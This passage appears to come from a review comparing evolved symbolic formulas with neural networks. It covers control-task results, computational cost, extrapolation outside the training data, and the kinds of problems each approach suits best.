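The table compares the best evolved controllers with the best neural ones. Lower penalties are better. The acrobot is a two-part pendulum that has to swing its end above a certain height. Size is the number of operations, variables and constants.

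| Task | Formula: penalty | Formula: size | Network: penalty | Network: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, noisy readings | 49.7 | 19 | 48.9 | 215 |
| Oscillator, speed hidden | 63.4 | 21 | 72.8 | 195 |
| Oscillator, properties vary | 45.6 | 25 | 47.8 | 215 |
| Acrobot, noisy readings | 112.8 | 20 | 98.5 | 231 |
| Acrobot, speeds hidden | 110.2 | 12 | 101.5 | 191 |
| Acrobot, force on both parts | 100.7 | 18 | 97.0 | 272 |
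| Chemical reactor | 845 | 27 | 1,018 | 215 |

The formulas outperformed the networks on three of the seven tasks and were about a tenth of their size. But these are the best results of 20 runs, and the networks were generally more consistent. When the oscillator's properties varied, some runs produced formulas with memory that did worse than every formula without memory. Someone who can do only one run might therefore get better results with a network.

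The formula's largest advantage over the network, on the reactor, may be partly due to the training budget. de Vries and colleagues trained both kinds of controller for the same number of generations, and the network was still improving when training ended. They also used an evolutionary method to train the networks, so the results do not show how the formulas would compare with networks trained by backpropagation.

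### Size and speed

A small formula should run faster than the network it replaces. For each prediction, the largest transistor network needs 4,480 multiplications and 128 hyperbolic tangents, while the printed formula needs 13 operations, including a square root and a logarithm. Circuit simulators evaluate such expressions repeatedly, so the saving could be substantial. However, Balamurali and colleagues did not time either version, and de Vries and colleagues do not report their controllers' response times.

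The speed of the whole system also depends on what else it computes. If a network takes up 20% of the running time, replacing it with a formula that takes no time makes the system only 1.25 times as fast. The same limit applied to Tan and colleagues' language model, where most of the layers still had to run.

Searching for the formula also takes time. Under the 2025 SRBench budgets, tuning and training can take seven hours for one run on one dataset. That time matters little for an equation that a simulator will use billions of times, but the search may not be worthwhile for a model that needs frequent refitting.

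### Predictions outside the training data

People often expect formulas to extrapolate better than networks, and some results support this. In the Lorenz and dark matter experiments, for example, the formulas beat the networks when researchers tested both on the same new data.

Other evidence is weaker than it looks. De Vries and colleagues changed the reactor's target temperature during a run, made the readings four times as noisy, and added a daily temperature cycle. The evolved controller kept the temperature near the target, but they did not test the neural controller under the same conditions. Balamurali and colleagues ran their formula at up to 1.2 volts, and the simulation remained stable. Their data stop at 0.7 volts, so they could not check whether the currents above that voltage were right.

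Formulas can also extrapolate badly. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, all 15 tools were less accurate outside the training range. Judging by the scores, the typical error outside that range was roughly four times as large as inside it for PySR, and more than 100 times as large for E2ESR, the transformer. Both tools return formulas, so having a formula is not enough to extrapolate well; it also needs approximately the right form.

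Even a formula that fits every known case may do so by coincidence. One of Aldeia and colleagues' datasets concerns the Titius–Bode rule, an 18th-century pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. The closest formula in the benchmark, 0.34·e^(1.51n) − 0.87 in standardized units, has an R² of 1.0 to two decimals. The original rule fitted the planets known at the time and later Uranus, but it put Neptune at about 39 times Earth's distance from the sun, while the real figure is 30. No accepted physical law explains the pattern, so there was no good reason to expect it to continue.

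### Which problems suit each kind of model

Formulas do best when a few meaningful inputs determine most of the answer. The transistor network had five inputs, and the reactor controller received two measured temperatures and a target. But having few inputs is not enough, since the networks outperformed the formulas on all three acrobot tasks, where the controller had at most four readings.

Short formulas work poorly when an outcome depends on many weak inputs. A 31-node formula made of two-input operators has 16 leaves, so it can use at most 16 inputs. If 100 independent inputs each explained 1% of the variation in a patient's risk, such a formula could explain at most 16% of it. A network could use all 100 inputs, but so could linear regression, which would be the better choice if their effects add up. Networks have a clearer advantage when many inputs also interact, as the pixels of an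 image or the words of a text do.

Data on how patients change over time may fall in between. In the intensive care study, the neural network that read the measurements as time series was somewhat more accurate than FEAT. Whether the extra accuracy justifies a much larger model depends on how doctors would use it.

Formulas also have an advantage when the relationship is smooth, because an expression built from arithmetic and functions such as logarithms usually has no sudden jumps or corners. When the true relationship has them, researchers can help the search. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), which looks for equations describing water waves, lets PySR use max(x, 0), which is zero up to a certain point and then rises. In another approach, a decision tree first divides the data into regions, and Operon then finds a separate formula for each. Researchers must suspect in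 advance that the relationship changes abruptly to use these aids. An ordinary network can approximate abrupt changes without that knowledge if it has enough data near them.
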